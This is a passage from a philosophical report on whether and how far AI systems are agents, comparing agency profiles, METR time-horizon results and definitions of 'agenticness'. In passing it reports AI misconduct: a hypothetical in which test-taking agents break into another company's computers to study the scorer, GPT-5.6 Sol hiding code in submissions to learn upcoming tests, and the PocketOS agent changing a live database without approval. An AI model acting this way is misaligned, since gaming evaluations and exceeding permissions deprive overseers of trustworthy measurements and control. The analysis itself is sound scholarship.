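The objection about externally set goals also assumes that AI systems only pursue goals that people give them. Kenton and colleagues' recommender is one reason to doubt this, since it could learn to influence people's opinions without anyone having given it that goal. In a more dramatic hypothetical case, hundreds of agents taking a cybersecurity test join forces and break into another company's computers, although nobody told them to. An investigator reads their messages and concludes that they attacked to find out how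 the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

Popa could call this a sub-goal, since knowing how the scorer works is useful for scoring well, which was what the agents were there to do. But an evaluation is meant to find out what a system can do, and a score is weaker evidence of that if the system has been studying the scorer. So if this was a sub-goal, it probably served a goal like getting a high score, which training can instil without anyone having wanted it as an end. Popa can still say that the agents failed by human standards, as she says of an imaginary toy robot that is supposed to entertain a child but injures her by running around the apartment. Yet the agents also seem to have been succeeding at something, and we can't tell what it was from human goals alone.

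It is unclear how much the investigator is claiming with the word "motivated". At a minimum, it implies that the agents' behaviour is better explained by their trying to learn how the scorer worked than by their trying to get the answers. This is a claim about goal-directedness, and one could test it as Kenton and colleagues suggest, by changing what the attack would achieve. If the claim is right, agents given a full description of the scorer at the start should have left the other company alone, while agents given the answers but no description should still have attacked it.

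On the standard theory, understanding the scorer was an agent's motive only if the agent wanted to understand it, believed the attack would help, and took part because of that desire and belief. With hundreds of agents involved, this could be true of some and not others. Some may have joined only because other agents suggested it in messages.

Even a motive in this fuller sense wouldn't satisfy an enactivist, because an agent that never found out how the scorer worked would not have fallen apart, the way a bacterium does when it finds no sugar. She can therefore accept everything the investigator concluded and still deny that any of the agents acted. But she would then have to say that hundreds of programs worked together towards an end that apparently no person had set for them, and that none of them acted in the sense that a single bacterium does.

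## What is an agency profile, and how is one drawn up?

Dung treats agency as having several parts, so the bacterium can be ahead in one respect and the hundreds of programs in another. If agency were a single property, someone would have to decide which of them really has it. He describes a system by its level on five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. These levels make up its agency profile, which one can picture as a point in a space with five axes. The idea comes from research on animals, where philosophers have drawn up similar profiles for consciousness and empathy.

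### The five dimensions

| Dimension | Minimal level | Higher level | Evidence for a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeks certain states in many situations and keeps to them in spite of disturbance | Chooses by combining what each action leads to with how good the result is | Behaviour, devaluation experiments like the one with rats, or the algorithm |
| Autonomy | Starts its own behaviour | Also relies more on learning than on built-in knowledge | Whether somebody has to set it going, and whether it picks up new behaviour and goals |
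| Efficacy | Controls a physical or virtual environment while a person supervises | Acts on the physical world with no help or monitoring | Whether its effects depend on somebody else's help |
| Planning | Has learned to do things for what they make possible later | Makes coherent plans over long periods | The algorithm, the training, or giving up a small gain now for a distant goal |
| Intentionality | Has beliefs, though Dung leaves open whether anything short of reflection is enough | Can reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them | Tests of belief revision and of metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking) |

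Dung takes the minimal level of goal-directedness from Dennett's intentional stance, so a system has a goal if saying so helps to predict, understand or control what it does. A chess program meets this standard, but according to Dung a pocket calculator doesn't, because it doesn't keep seeking or maintaining any state.

Dung denied autonomy to televisions and ChatGPT, because a television is inactive until somebody switches it on and ChatGPT did nothing until somebody typed a prompt. Computer-controlled video game characters have a little autonomy, because they keep behaving without being prompted. Cats have a lot, because they also acquire new preferences over their lives.

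A program has no efficacy if it only gives advice that a person has to act on. Dung accepts the awkward consequence that people with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, also lack efficacy. He still counts them as agents, with high scores on everything else.

### Why goals come first

On Dung's account, a robot that picks each movement at random has neither autonomy nor efficacy, though it seems to have both because it starts itself and knocks things over without help. Its movements serve no purpose, and independence from other people's control arguably means having goals that one pursues independently. Dung holds that a system with no goal-directedness also scores zero on the other four dimensions and isn't an agent. He regards those four as conceptually independent of one another.

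One could equally well say that the robot is autonomous but not an agent. With Dung's wording, though, a mistake about whether a system has goals invalidates its whole profile.

Dung also gives a rule for comparing systems. A has more agency than B only if A scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. In symbols, with a₁ to a₅ for A's scores and b₁ to b₅ for B's:

A has more agency than B if and only if aᵢ ≥ bᵢ for every i, and aⱼ > bⱼ for some j

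The rule never adds scores together, so nobody has to decide how to weigh planning against efficacy, but it leaves many pairs unranked. If all the scores were random and independent, with no ties, A would beat B on all five dimensions with probability (½)⁵, or 1 in 32, and B would beat A just as often, so only one pair in 16 would be ranked. With four dimensions it would be one in 8, and with eight, one in 128. Real scores tend to rise and fall together, so the rule ranks more pairs than that in practice, but each extra dimension can leave more pairs unranked.

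### Seven profiles

In the table below, scores without an asterisk are Dung's or follow from what he says. An asterisk marks the report writer's own judgement, made by applying Dung's criteria to a case he leaves open.

| System | Goal-directedness | Autonomy | Efficacy | Planning | Intentionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | None | None | None | None | None |
| Bacterium | Minimal | Minimal | High* | None | None |
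| Chess engine, written by hand | High* | None* | Low* | None* | None* |
| Chatbot of 2023, without tools | Minimal | None | None | Minimal at most* | Probably none* |
| Language agent, late 2026 | At least minimal* | Minimal* | Low, sometimes higher* | Well above minimal* | Open* |
| Cat | Probably high* | High | High | At least minimal | Open* |
| Adult human | High | High | High | High | High |

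By Dung's rule, the language agent has more agency than the chatbot, and the human has more than the language agent. The language agent and the bacterium can't be ranked against each other, because the language agent is better at planning but the bacterium needs nobody's help to affect its surroundings. This partly agrees with the enactivist's view of bacteria without denying that the programs act.

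Dung's efficacy scale measures how directly a system affects the physical world, not how much. A bacterium scores high because it moves itself towards sugar without human assistance, while a program that can erase a company's records gets only a modest score.

Dung mentions chess engines only as an example of minimal goal-directedness. But a conventional engine fits his description of the higher level, because it has rules for what each move leads to and a separate formula for how good a position is, and it combines them to choose a move.

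Planning is harder to score, because Dung follows Butlin in counting only what a system has learned. If programmers wrote the engine's search and its formula, it could look twenty moves ahead and still score zero for planning. Yet Dung also says we can tell AlphaGo has some planning ability just from knowing that it runs Monte Carlo simulations, which try out many possible continuations before it chooses a move. Programmers wrote that procedure too. Dung may be thinking of what AlphaGo learned about which positions are good, but then the simulations alone aren't enough. It would be simpler to count looking ahead as planning, whether learned or programmed, and to score learning separately.

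The case for the language agent's minimal autonomy rests on a comparison with video-game characters. Somebody has to start the agent or the game, but both then carry on without further prompting. The agent's efficacy depends on the permissions people give it. The PocketOS agent changed a live database, and according to Crane, nobody approved the command. An agent that had to ask before every command would score close to zero on efficacy, even if it ran on the same model.

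### How far ahead can a language agent plan?

Planning is probably the score that has changed most since Dung wrote about ChatGPT. Much of the evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to a model. The model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) gives a reason to connect this measure with planning, since agents often seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than with any single step.

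According to Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the horizons have grown from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, to 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which the PocketOS agent ran on. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, reached at least 16 hours, though only five of the 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

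METR got no usable figure for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, because the estimate was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how one treats the model's cheating. According to METR's summary (2026), which OpenAI had to approve before publication, one of the model's tricks was to hide code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal information about upcoming tests. This looks like planning in Dung's sense, since the hidden code was useful only for what it would make possible later.

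In November, METR published new results that added much longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially, while models remained weaker at tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

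The horizon also depends heavily on the success rate required. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. Suppose a model failed only because of a small, constant risk of going wrong in each minute of a task. If p is its chance of getting through one minute, its chance of finishing a task of t minutes is pᵗ, and its 80% horizon is log 0.8 / log 0.5, or about 32%, of its 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5 that would be about an hour and a half. The real figure is less than a third of this, so the model must fail many short tasks for reasons that have little to do with their length. A horizon therefore measures more than how long a system can stick to a plan.

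Results from ordinary work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. Success also varied by type of work, with agents completing 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running models. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates from such data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his correction for vague or impossible requests. Part of the gap arises because METR measures how long tasks take generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the project can be up to ten times faster.

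An agent can also finish a long task without planning far ahead. A programmer can spend a whole day running the tests, fixing the first error and running them again. Giving up something now for a more distant goal, which is Dung's own criterion, would be better evidence of long-term planning than the length of a task. Still, an agent that completes over a third of jobs lasting half a working day or more has clearly gone beyond the minimal level, which requires only that it has learned to take some steps for the sake of later ones. But people plan careers and save for retirement, which involves looking much further ahead than any task in these figures.

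### Six virtues and the accounts that lack them

Dung defends his choice of dimensions as useful. He claims six virtues for the account and says many rivals lack some of them. He rarely names the rivals, so the examples in this list are suggestions.

- Origin-neutrality: something can be an agent whether evolution, an engineer or anything else produced it. People who say that AI systems don't act because somebody else chose their goals give this up.
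- Multiple realizability: agency doesn't depend on one kind of material or structure. An account that requires metabolism makes this much harder to satisfy.
- A distinctive epistemic role: agency explains things that sentience, rationality or cognition doesn't. If all and only living things were agents, it would be hard to say what calling something an agent adds to calling it alive.
- Faithfulness to established usage: the account stays close to what people already mean. Floridi and Sanders's broadest definition, which covers earthquakes, does not.
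- Determinacy: there is usually a fact about whether something is an agent, and tests can help to find it. Timaite and Castelle deny this when they say that neither group of observers was right about the chatbot.
- Informativeness: the account tells us how agents differ. Himma's definition sorts systems only into agents and non-agents.

Enactivists will object that origin-neutrality and multiple realizability are virtues only if machines can be agents. Dung admits that he assumes machine agency is conceptually possible. His reason is that an account that excludes machines from the start can't explain how they differ from one another. He says that if agency turned out to need a living body, that should be a discovery. This doesn't answer the enactivists' own argument, which is about norms and doesn't exclude machines by definition.

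Dung's account isn't fully origin-neutral either. If two systems look ahead equally well, but one learned to do so and the other was programmed to, only the one that learned counts as planning. Dung asks for neutrality only "to some extent", so this doesn't contradict him, but it weakens his advantage over rivals who also consider a system's history.

The most convincing argument for agency profiles is that they are more informative than a simple yes or no, which wouldn't distinguish a chatbot that can only suggest a command from a language agent that can run it. That difference matters to anyone deciding what to let a system do, even if they think neither is an agent.

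### Why these dimensions?

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) made a different selection in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. They compared seven definitions from computer science and settled on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, each with levels from 0 to 5. Goal complexity ranges from pursuing one goal directly, through breaking goals into many parts, to generating new goals. Generality is the range of tasks a system can handle. They want to help people govern AI systems, and they don't require an agent to have mental states like those of humans. They scored four systems, the newest of which is now about two years old.

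| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Dung gives ChatGPT no efficacy because a person has to act on what it writes. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give it a 2 because its replies can influence what people think and decide. Their score is better for a regulator, since bad medical advice can do harm even though a patient has to act on it. Dung's is better for working out who did what, because the patient, not ChatGPT, takes the pills.

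They calculate efficacy from two things, how much a system can change its environment and what kind of environment it is. If constrained, intermediate and comprehensive impact count as 1, 2 and 3, and simulated, mediated and physical environments do too, their scores fit a simple formula:

efficacy = impact + environment − 1

Complete control of a video game therefore scores 3, the same as slight control of a physical robot. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that these weights may need adjusting. The types of environment also leave a gap, because a live database is neither "mediated" (affected by the system only through people) nor "physical" (containing tangible objects). The PocketOS agent had no human intermediary and moved no object, but PocketOS's customers depended on the records in the database.

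The choice of dimensions can change how systems rank under Dung's rule for comparing them. Applied to the four profiles above, the rule gives Claude more agency than ChatGPT or AlphaGo, and Waymo more than AlphaGo. It does not rank Waymo against Claude, because Waymo scores higher on autonomy and efficacy but lower on generality. If generality were not counted as part of agency, Waymo would have more agency than Claude.

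Generality, the ability to work in many fields, probably doesn't make a system more of an agent. A woman who has only learned to bake bread is no less an agent than her neighbour who can also sail and speak Greek. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that generality isn't an explicit part of every definition they surveyed. They have a good practical reason to include it in an agency profile, since a system that works in many fields can cause trouble in all of them, but that reason concerns risk and doesn't necessarily make generality part of agency.

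Crook, in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, collected properties from philosophy, biology, psychology, social science and AI and merged them into eight dimensions: autonomy, goal-directedness, reflexivity, structural coherence, embodiment, flexibility, learning and temporal coherence. His main example is a program that recommends videos and learns from how long people watch. He roughly estimates that it is high on goal-directedness and structural coherence, fairly high on learning and flexibility, and very low on embodiment and reflexivity.

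Crook wanted a small set of dimensions that would capture how the systems in this literature vary. He uses the resulting profiles to explain how a system can work against people without their noticing. People recognise agents mostly by seeing that they have bodies, move without being pushed, and pursue something over time. The recommender shows little of this, but it learns and adapts well enough to work against what its users want for themselves, and they may lose hours to it without realising this. A profile that left out embodiment would miss part of the reason they don't notice.

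*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) lists preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence, but doesn't claim that these are sufficient. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) lists intention, execution, adaptation and delimitation. Some form of goal pursuit or independence recurs across such lists. However, their authors read one another and draw on the same earlier work, so this agreement is weaker evidence that they have found something real than independent agreement would be.

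Whether the differences are a problem depends on what a profile is for. Dung says his account can be read as a theory of what agency really is or just as a proposal for a useful concept. His list and the one designed for regulators don't compete as useful concepts, but the lists can't all be complete as theories of what agency is. Nor can we choose between those theories by usefulness, because each is useful for something different. The pragmatic reading is easier to defend, but it means we can't use an agency profile to settle whether the PocketOS agent really acted, only to compare it with other systems in ways that somebody cares about.

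### Is autonomy one thing?

Dung's autonomy dimension combines starting one's own behaviour with having learned it. The learning part comes from Russell and Norvig, who write in their textbook that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own perception and learning. Their remark doesn't mention whether the agent starts its own behaviour. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) notes that many writers on AI agents rely on this remark.

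A cat has both of these abilities and a television has neither, but a system can also have just one. A security robot that patrols by fixed rules starts its own rounds but has learned nothing, while a chatbot from 2023 learned nearly everything it could do but never started anything. Dung counts learning only in systems that start their own actions, so he would give the robot a minimal score and the chatbot zero, the same as the television. His scale therefore does not capture the large difference between the chatbot and the television.

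He could reply that both abilities are forms of independence from other people. They are, but a system that starts itself is independent of its user, while one that learns is independent of its designer. Someone about to leave an agent alone with a database overnight mainly wants to know whether it will do things nobody asked for. Whether its abilities were learned or programmed is a separate question, which bears more on whether the designer could have predicted them.

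Language agents are also hard to rate for autonomy, because it isn't clear whether their training counts as their own learning. Nobody programmed the model's knowledge by hand, but a company chose the text and the rewards. If training counts, the agent's autonomy in the table of seven should be high, like the cat's. If only what it learns while working counts, such as a note to itself about a user's habits, minimal is about right. *Active Inference* (2026) argues more generally that autonomy has several dimensions and that a single scale oversimplifies it. Crook's list already separates autonomy from learning, and Dung could do the same without giving up the rest of his account, though with a sixth dimension he could rank fewer systems against each other.

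### Does a Dennettian base fit the rest?

At the lowest level of Dung's account, a system needs only a useful pattern of behaviour to have a goal. The higher levels require particular things inside the system, such as separate representations of actions and outcomes, or beliefs that cause behaviour. This difference is deliberate, because Dung agrees with Dennett that patterns of behaviour are objective and matter to agency, but denies that agency consists only of such patterns.

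One advantage of this is that Block's lookup-table machine could get credit for the pattern and still score low on everything that depends on mechanism. That verdict is more natural than calling it a full agent or saying that it has nothing in common with one. But the base is less secure than it looks. Dung says that large language models, before any further training, have the goal of predicting text accurately, but he denies that a calculator has the goal of getting sums right. Yet someone who knows nothing about the calculator's circuits can predict that it will show 56 for 7 × 8 by assuming that it gets sums right. If the calculator lacks a goal because it doesn't seek or maintain any state, it's hard to see what state a bare language model maintains either. A defender could reply that the model copes with disturbance, since it still continues a sentence sensibly when a word is misspelled,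 while a calculator given a wrong digit returns the wrong answer. That difference is real, but it's a rather weak basis for a whole profile.

Dung's rule has a worse problem at the other extreme. A woman so completely paralysed that she can't even move her eyes might spend the afternoon planning what she'll say to her sister if she recovers. She has beliefs, wants things and thinks ahead, but she produces no behaviour for anyone to predict. Taken literally, the rule implies that she isn't goal-directed, and so isn't an agent at all. Dung surely doesn't intend this, given what he says about people who can still move their eyes.

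He could reply that the pattern includes what she would do if she could move, or that planning a conversation is something she does. Both replies are sensible, but they appeal to what is going on inside her. It would be simpler to say that a system is minimally goal-directed if it either shows the pattern or has the inner states that normally produce it. An engineer who found such states in a language agent could then score it before anyone connected it to a database.

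## Is agency a matter of degree?

Scores for planning or autonomy make it natural to call some systems more agentic than others. Many computer scientists now do this, and some use "agenticness" for the degree to which a system has the features commonly associated with agents. A defender of the standard theory is more likely to ask whether the system can act at all. The two sides disagree less than it seems, because "degree" can mean several different things.

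### Where "agenticness" came from

Computer scientists distinguished stronger and weaker kinds of agent long before they had language models. In 1995 Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings described a weak notion of agency, which required autonomy, social ability, responsiveness and initiative, and a stronger one that added human-like properties such as belief and obligation. In *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, Bent (2025) calls this the first discussion of agenticness as a spectrum, although Wooldridge and Jennings described only two notions rather than a range of degrees.

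In 2020 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo listed six traits that a system can have to different degrees: self-awareness, planning, choosing plans by their outcomes, sensitivity to large-scale and long-term effects, internal unity, and flexibility. He thought that a calculator probably has none of them, while a GPS navigator chooses plans by their outcomes to a limited extent, because it sends drivers around traffic jams. Ngo wanted to work out which advanced systems might seek power. He argued that an intelligent system wouldn't develop these traits unless its training selected for them.

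Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, also declined to define agency as something a system either has or lacks. They named four characteristics that tend to increase it, especially in combination:

- Underspecification: the system can accomplish a goal without anyone spelling out how.
- Directness of impact: it affects the world without a human in between.
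- Goal-directedness: it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a measurable objective.
- Long-term planning: it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions about the distant future.

A system that can compile a literature review from the topic alone has more agency, on Chan and colleagues' account, than a search engine, which leaves the user to type the queries, read the papers and take notes. They chose the word "agency" to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do. They add that this doesn't make people any less responsible, since an employer can be liable for the harm that a carelessly hired employee causes.

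They don't always keep to their own approach. They write that many factory robots are highly autonomous but have no agency, because the robots affect only the products they are making. But a robot that welds car doors unsupervised has a direct impact and a clear objective, so by their list it should have at least a little agency.

Also in 2023, OpenAI published a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*. It defines a system's agenticness as how far it can "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments" without much supervision, a definition many later writers have used. The paper breaks agenticness down into goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability, and independent execution.

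This definition depends on success, which gives odd results. In an example from the white paper, a user who doesn't live in Japan asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The purchase counts against the assistant's agenticness because it didn't achieve the user's goal. A person who bought the ticket would have acted foolishly, but she would have acted just as much as someone who went to the local shop. Shavit and colleagues also say that agenticness is distinct from the generality of a system's abilities, yet their measure of goal complexity depends partly on how wide a range of goals the system can achieve.

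### Why "agentic" and not "agent"?

Several of these writers use "agentic" to avoid having to call a system an agent. Shavit and colleagues want a word for a property instead of a category, though they sometimes write "agents" because it's the usual term. Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, note that people have long used "agent" loosely for chatbots and other software that mimics human behaviour. Bent also avoids "agency", because philosophers and sociologists use it for a being's capacity to act intentionally and meaningfully in a social or moral setting. Bent's "agenticness" covers only agent-like features, whether or not the system has agency in that sense.

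This wording avoids an unsupported claim, but it also means that a high score can't settle whether the PocketOS agent acted, because a system's score can rise without the system becoming any more of an agent. Facal reports that Anandi Hattiangadi of Stockholm University told the Montreal symposium that language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions and aren't agents in any meaningful sense. She could hold this view and still accept every agenticness score in this literature.

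The category also tends to come back. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) begins with degrees of agency, which it takes to be low in image classifiers, and then calls systems with relatively high degrees "agents". That is how people use "tall", and it does no harm as long as readers remember that the authors chose the cut-off. (Timaite and Castelle would reject even the comparison, because they think agency is a status that people grant.)

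### Minimum requirements with a scale above them

Bent combines a yes-or-no test with a spectrum. To count as an agent at all, a system must meet three requirements:

- It has a lasting and measurable effect on its environment.
- It pursues goals through plans with several steps, and adapts them to its circumstances.
- It keeps a record of the state of its environment that persists between interactions and influences its decisions.

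A simple chatbot fails this test. A system that passes is rated threshold, intermediate or advanced on each of five dimensions: environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence, learning, and autonomy. Temporal coherence means keeping an up-to-date memory and using it consistently over time. Bent rates an ordinary robot vacuum cleaner as threshold for environmental interaction and goal-directed behaviour. It is intermediate for temporal coherence and autonomy because it stores a map and returns to its charger when the battery runs low. An assistant that books a user's travel and makes calls for her is intermediate on everything except learning.

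Setting a minimum avoids having to call a pocket calculator very slightly agentic. But Bent applies the test unevenly, excluding old-fashioned expert systems partly because they don't learn. Learning isn't one of the three requirements, and the vacuum cleaner can't improve with experience either. The requirements also include terms that are matters of degree. A language model with tools may pass if its effect on the environment is "genuine", and somebody has to decide how much of an effect that takes.

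*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) also sets a minimum for agency and allows for degrees above it. The minimum, which the paper calls "a floor, not a score", consists of standing intent, perception of the situation, a way of judging what is significant, selection within constraints, and feedback that leads to revision. But a system can meet this minimum with only partial versions of the five elements, so someone still has to decide how complete each one must be.

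### Four things that "degree" can mean

People who agree that agency comes in degrees may have quite different things in mind:

- More of one quantity. One room is warmer than another because it has a higher temperature.
- More conditions met. A house with wiring and plumbing is closer to being finished than one with only wiring.
- A higher level in a hierarchy. A doctorate ranks above a master's degree, although no quantity measures the gap between them.
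- A vague boundary. Someone standing in a doorway is neither clearly in the room nor clearly outside it. But if two people are sitting by the window, neither is more in the room than the other.

The example of the room shows that a concept can have borderline cases without being a matter of degree. Shavit and colleagues say that there is no clear line between "agents" and systems like GPT-4, and that agenticness is instead best understood as having several dimensions. They may be right about the dimensions, but that doesn't follow from the lack of a clear line.

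Some measures track a single quantity, such as MacDermott and colleagues' score for goal-directedness, but that score covers only one part of agency and can't compare systems across very different tasks. When Chan and colleagues write that a system has more agency, they mostly mean that it meets more of the conditions for agency, or meets them more fully.

Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, defends a hierarchy with three levels of agency. The top level requires the mental states of the standard theory, and the bottom level requires only Barandiaran and colleagues' three conditions for minimal agency. Longin thinks all AI systems meet these conditions because he accepts a programmed goal, such as reducing errors, as a norm, whereas Barandiaran and colleagues require a system to generate its own norms. For the middle level, he suggests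 a "minimal theory of mind", the simple abilities that psychologists have used to explain how young children and apes keep track of what others believe. A small child may notice where her brother last saw the biscuits and expect him to look there, without having the idea of a belief.

The middle level is a strange choice, because it concerns understanding others more than acting. An animal that lived alone and never had to predict another animal's behaviour might fail it, even if it had beliefs and desires of its own. A hierarchy also works only if everything at one level meets the conditions of the levels below. If language agents turned out to have beliefs and desires that caused their behaviour, they would be at Longin's top level. But language agents don't maintain themselves, so they would fail the bottom level if Barandiaran and colleagues are right about what their own conditions require.

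At the symposium, Sebo described three levels of agency, each of which adds something to the one before. Minimal agency, which a bacterium might have, involves goal-directed behaviour, interaction with an environment and adaptive autonomy. Intentional agency, which a cat might have, adds beliefs, desires and intentions. Rational agency, which Sebo associates most closely with adult humans, adds the ability to assess one's own beliefs and desires and revise them in light of reasons.

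Sebo connects these levels with different moral questions and advises against asking whether AI systems are "really" agents. Dominic Martin of the Université du Québec à Montréal similarly advised starting from the question at stake, such as who is responsible. This is sensible, but it doesn't eliminate yes-or-no questions. Deciding whether a language agent has intentional agency still requires knowing whether it has beliefs and desires, which defenders of the standard theory were already asking.

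A hierarchy of agency can also start too low. *Extended Creativity* (2025) adopts a scheme from the sociologists Werner Rammert and Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer, who wanted neither to reserve agency for humans nor to treat everything as equally an agent. The lowest level is causal agency, the capacity to produce effects, and the level above it is the ability to respond to context and choose among alternatives. A fire that burns a log would have causal agency. If that counts as a low degree of agency, then everything that affects anything is an agent to some degree, and the word no longer distinguishes acting from having an effect.

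### Why one overall score misleads

If agency has several dimensions, it's tempting to add the scores together. Suppose that system A scores 4, 4, 4, 1 and 0 on five dimensions and system B scores 3, 1, 1, 4 and 3. A leads by 13 to 12. But if the fourth dimension is planning and someone thinks that planning should count double, B leads by 16 to 14. With a weight of w on planning, the totals are

A = 12 + w

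B = 8 + 4w

so B is ahead whenever w is greater than 4/3. To say that A is more of an agent, one would need a reason to think that planning counts for at most a third more than each of the other dimensions, and nobody has given one.

Equal weights don't solve the problem, because the levels are usually only ranks, and the step from 0 to 1 may be much bigger than the step from 1 to 2. If that first step were three times as big as each later step, the levels 0 to 4 would be worth 0, 3, 4, 5 and 6 points. B would then lead by 22 to 21, even though all five dimensions count equally. A rule like Dung's, which ranks one system above another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension, would leave A and B unranked.

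The same thing happens with real systems. Wissuchek and Zschech score systems from 0 to 3 on eight dimensions and add the scores in two groups of four. "Cognitive agency" combines knowledge, reasoning, self-improvement and alignment with norms, and "environmental agency" combines perception, interactivity, mode of operation and use of context. A group total of 6 counts as high. They scored four products as they were in February 2025. Two were from OpenAI: Deep Research, which wrote research reports, and Operator, which used websites. The other two were Microsoft Copilot products. The last two columns of the table combine the two group totals, which Wissuchek and Zschech don't do, to show how much the result would depend on the weights.

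| System | Cognitive | Environmental | Type | All eight added | With reasoning doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Chat | 4 | 2 | Simple agent | 6 | 6 |
| Deep Research | 7 | 3 | Research agent | 10 | 12 |
| Copilot Agents | 5 | 6 | Task agent | 11 | 11 |
| Operator | 8 | 6 | Complex agent | 14 | 16 |

Copilot Agents score one point higher than Deep Research, but one point lower if reasoning counts double. Even the two group totals are sensitive to small changes in scoring. Copilot Agents and Operator both have exactly 6 points for environmental agency, so losing one point on any of four dimensions would put either of them in a different type. Wissuchek and Zschech admit they had to estimate some scores because the companies had published too little information.

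A total score also doesn't show what went into it. Operator gets two of its points for adjusting its behaviour to social and ethical norms. That is useful to know about a product, but a swindler is as much an agent as an honest person. Someone with a specific purpose, such as an insurer estimating how much damage a system might do, can choose weights that predict damage and test them against claims. The resulting score would measure risk, though, and there is no comparable way to test weights meant to measure agency itself.

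### The case for a yes-or-no concept

Longin grants that the narrow view has the advantage of separating action from mere behaviour. Either the PocketOS agent deleted the volume or the deletion was just an event in a machine. Saying that it 60% deleted the volume makes sense only as a statement about how sure we are. Many other capacities also look all-or-nothing. An Olympic champion swims far better than someone who can barely get across the pool, but both can swim. If agency is the capacity to act, better planning may make a system better at acting without making it more of an agent.

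This seems right, and it's a good reason to be careful with phrases like "increasingly agentic". But it doesn't show that the boundary is sharp. A child learning to swim goes through a few days when it isn't clear whether she can. Some human behaviour is also hard to classify, such as drumming one's fingers on a table without noticing, which isn't a reflex but is hardly done on purpose. So agency might be a yes-or-no concept with borderline cases, like being in a room.

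People who want a sharper line often appeal to responsibility. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) points out that well-known accounts of responsibility presuppose an agent who can deliberate. Frankfurt emphasised reflection on one's own motives, and John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza required responsible agents to be able to recognise and respond to reasons. A court has to decide whether someone was responsible. Alexis Morin-Martel of McGill University told the symposium that ordinary life also depends on treating other people as answerable, which means expecting them to explain themselves or apologise. Demanding an apology, like reaching a verdict, is hard to do by degrees.

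The usual reply is that a yes-or-no status can rest on capacities that come in degrees. Eyesight varies continuously, but a licensing authority sets a minimum, and a driver either meets it or doesn't. The ability to respond to reasons also varies, for instance between a six-year-old and a sixteen-year-old, but the law can still set an age of criminal responsibility. The threshold may also depend on the decision. In English law, a patient can have the mental capacity to agree to a blood test but not to a complicated operation. P. F. Strawson, whose work Morin-Martel drew on, thought parents can't treat small children as either fully answerable or not answerable at all.

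The argument from responsibility also fails to establish a threshold for agency. A cat that pushes a glass off a table acts, but nobody thinks it is morally responsible, so a threshold for responsibility can't be the threshold for agency. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, avoids conflating the two by sorting agency into kinds instead of degrees. The typology classifies agency as moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight combinations. One can then ask whether an AI system is a legal agent without assuming that it is a moral one.

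These replies leave open whether the threshold for agency is discovered or chosen. It may be like the boiling point of water, in which case a gradual increase in a system's capacities leads to an important change at some point that researchers could discover. The standard theory suggests a threshold of this kind, since it implies that a system without beliefs and desires doesn't act, however well it plans. If the threshold is more like a legal voting age, people have to decide where to put it, and they might reasonably put it in different places for different purposes.

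### Is agency a natural kind?

A natural kind is a category that reflects how the world is divided up, independently of our interests. Gold is the standard example, because every gold atom has 79 protons regardless of what people want. Weeds are not a natural kind, because a plant is a weed only if it grows where a gardener doesn't want it.

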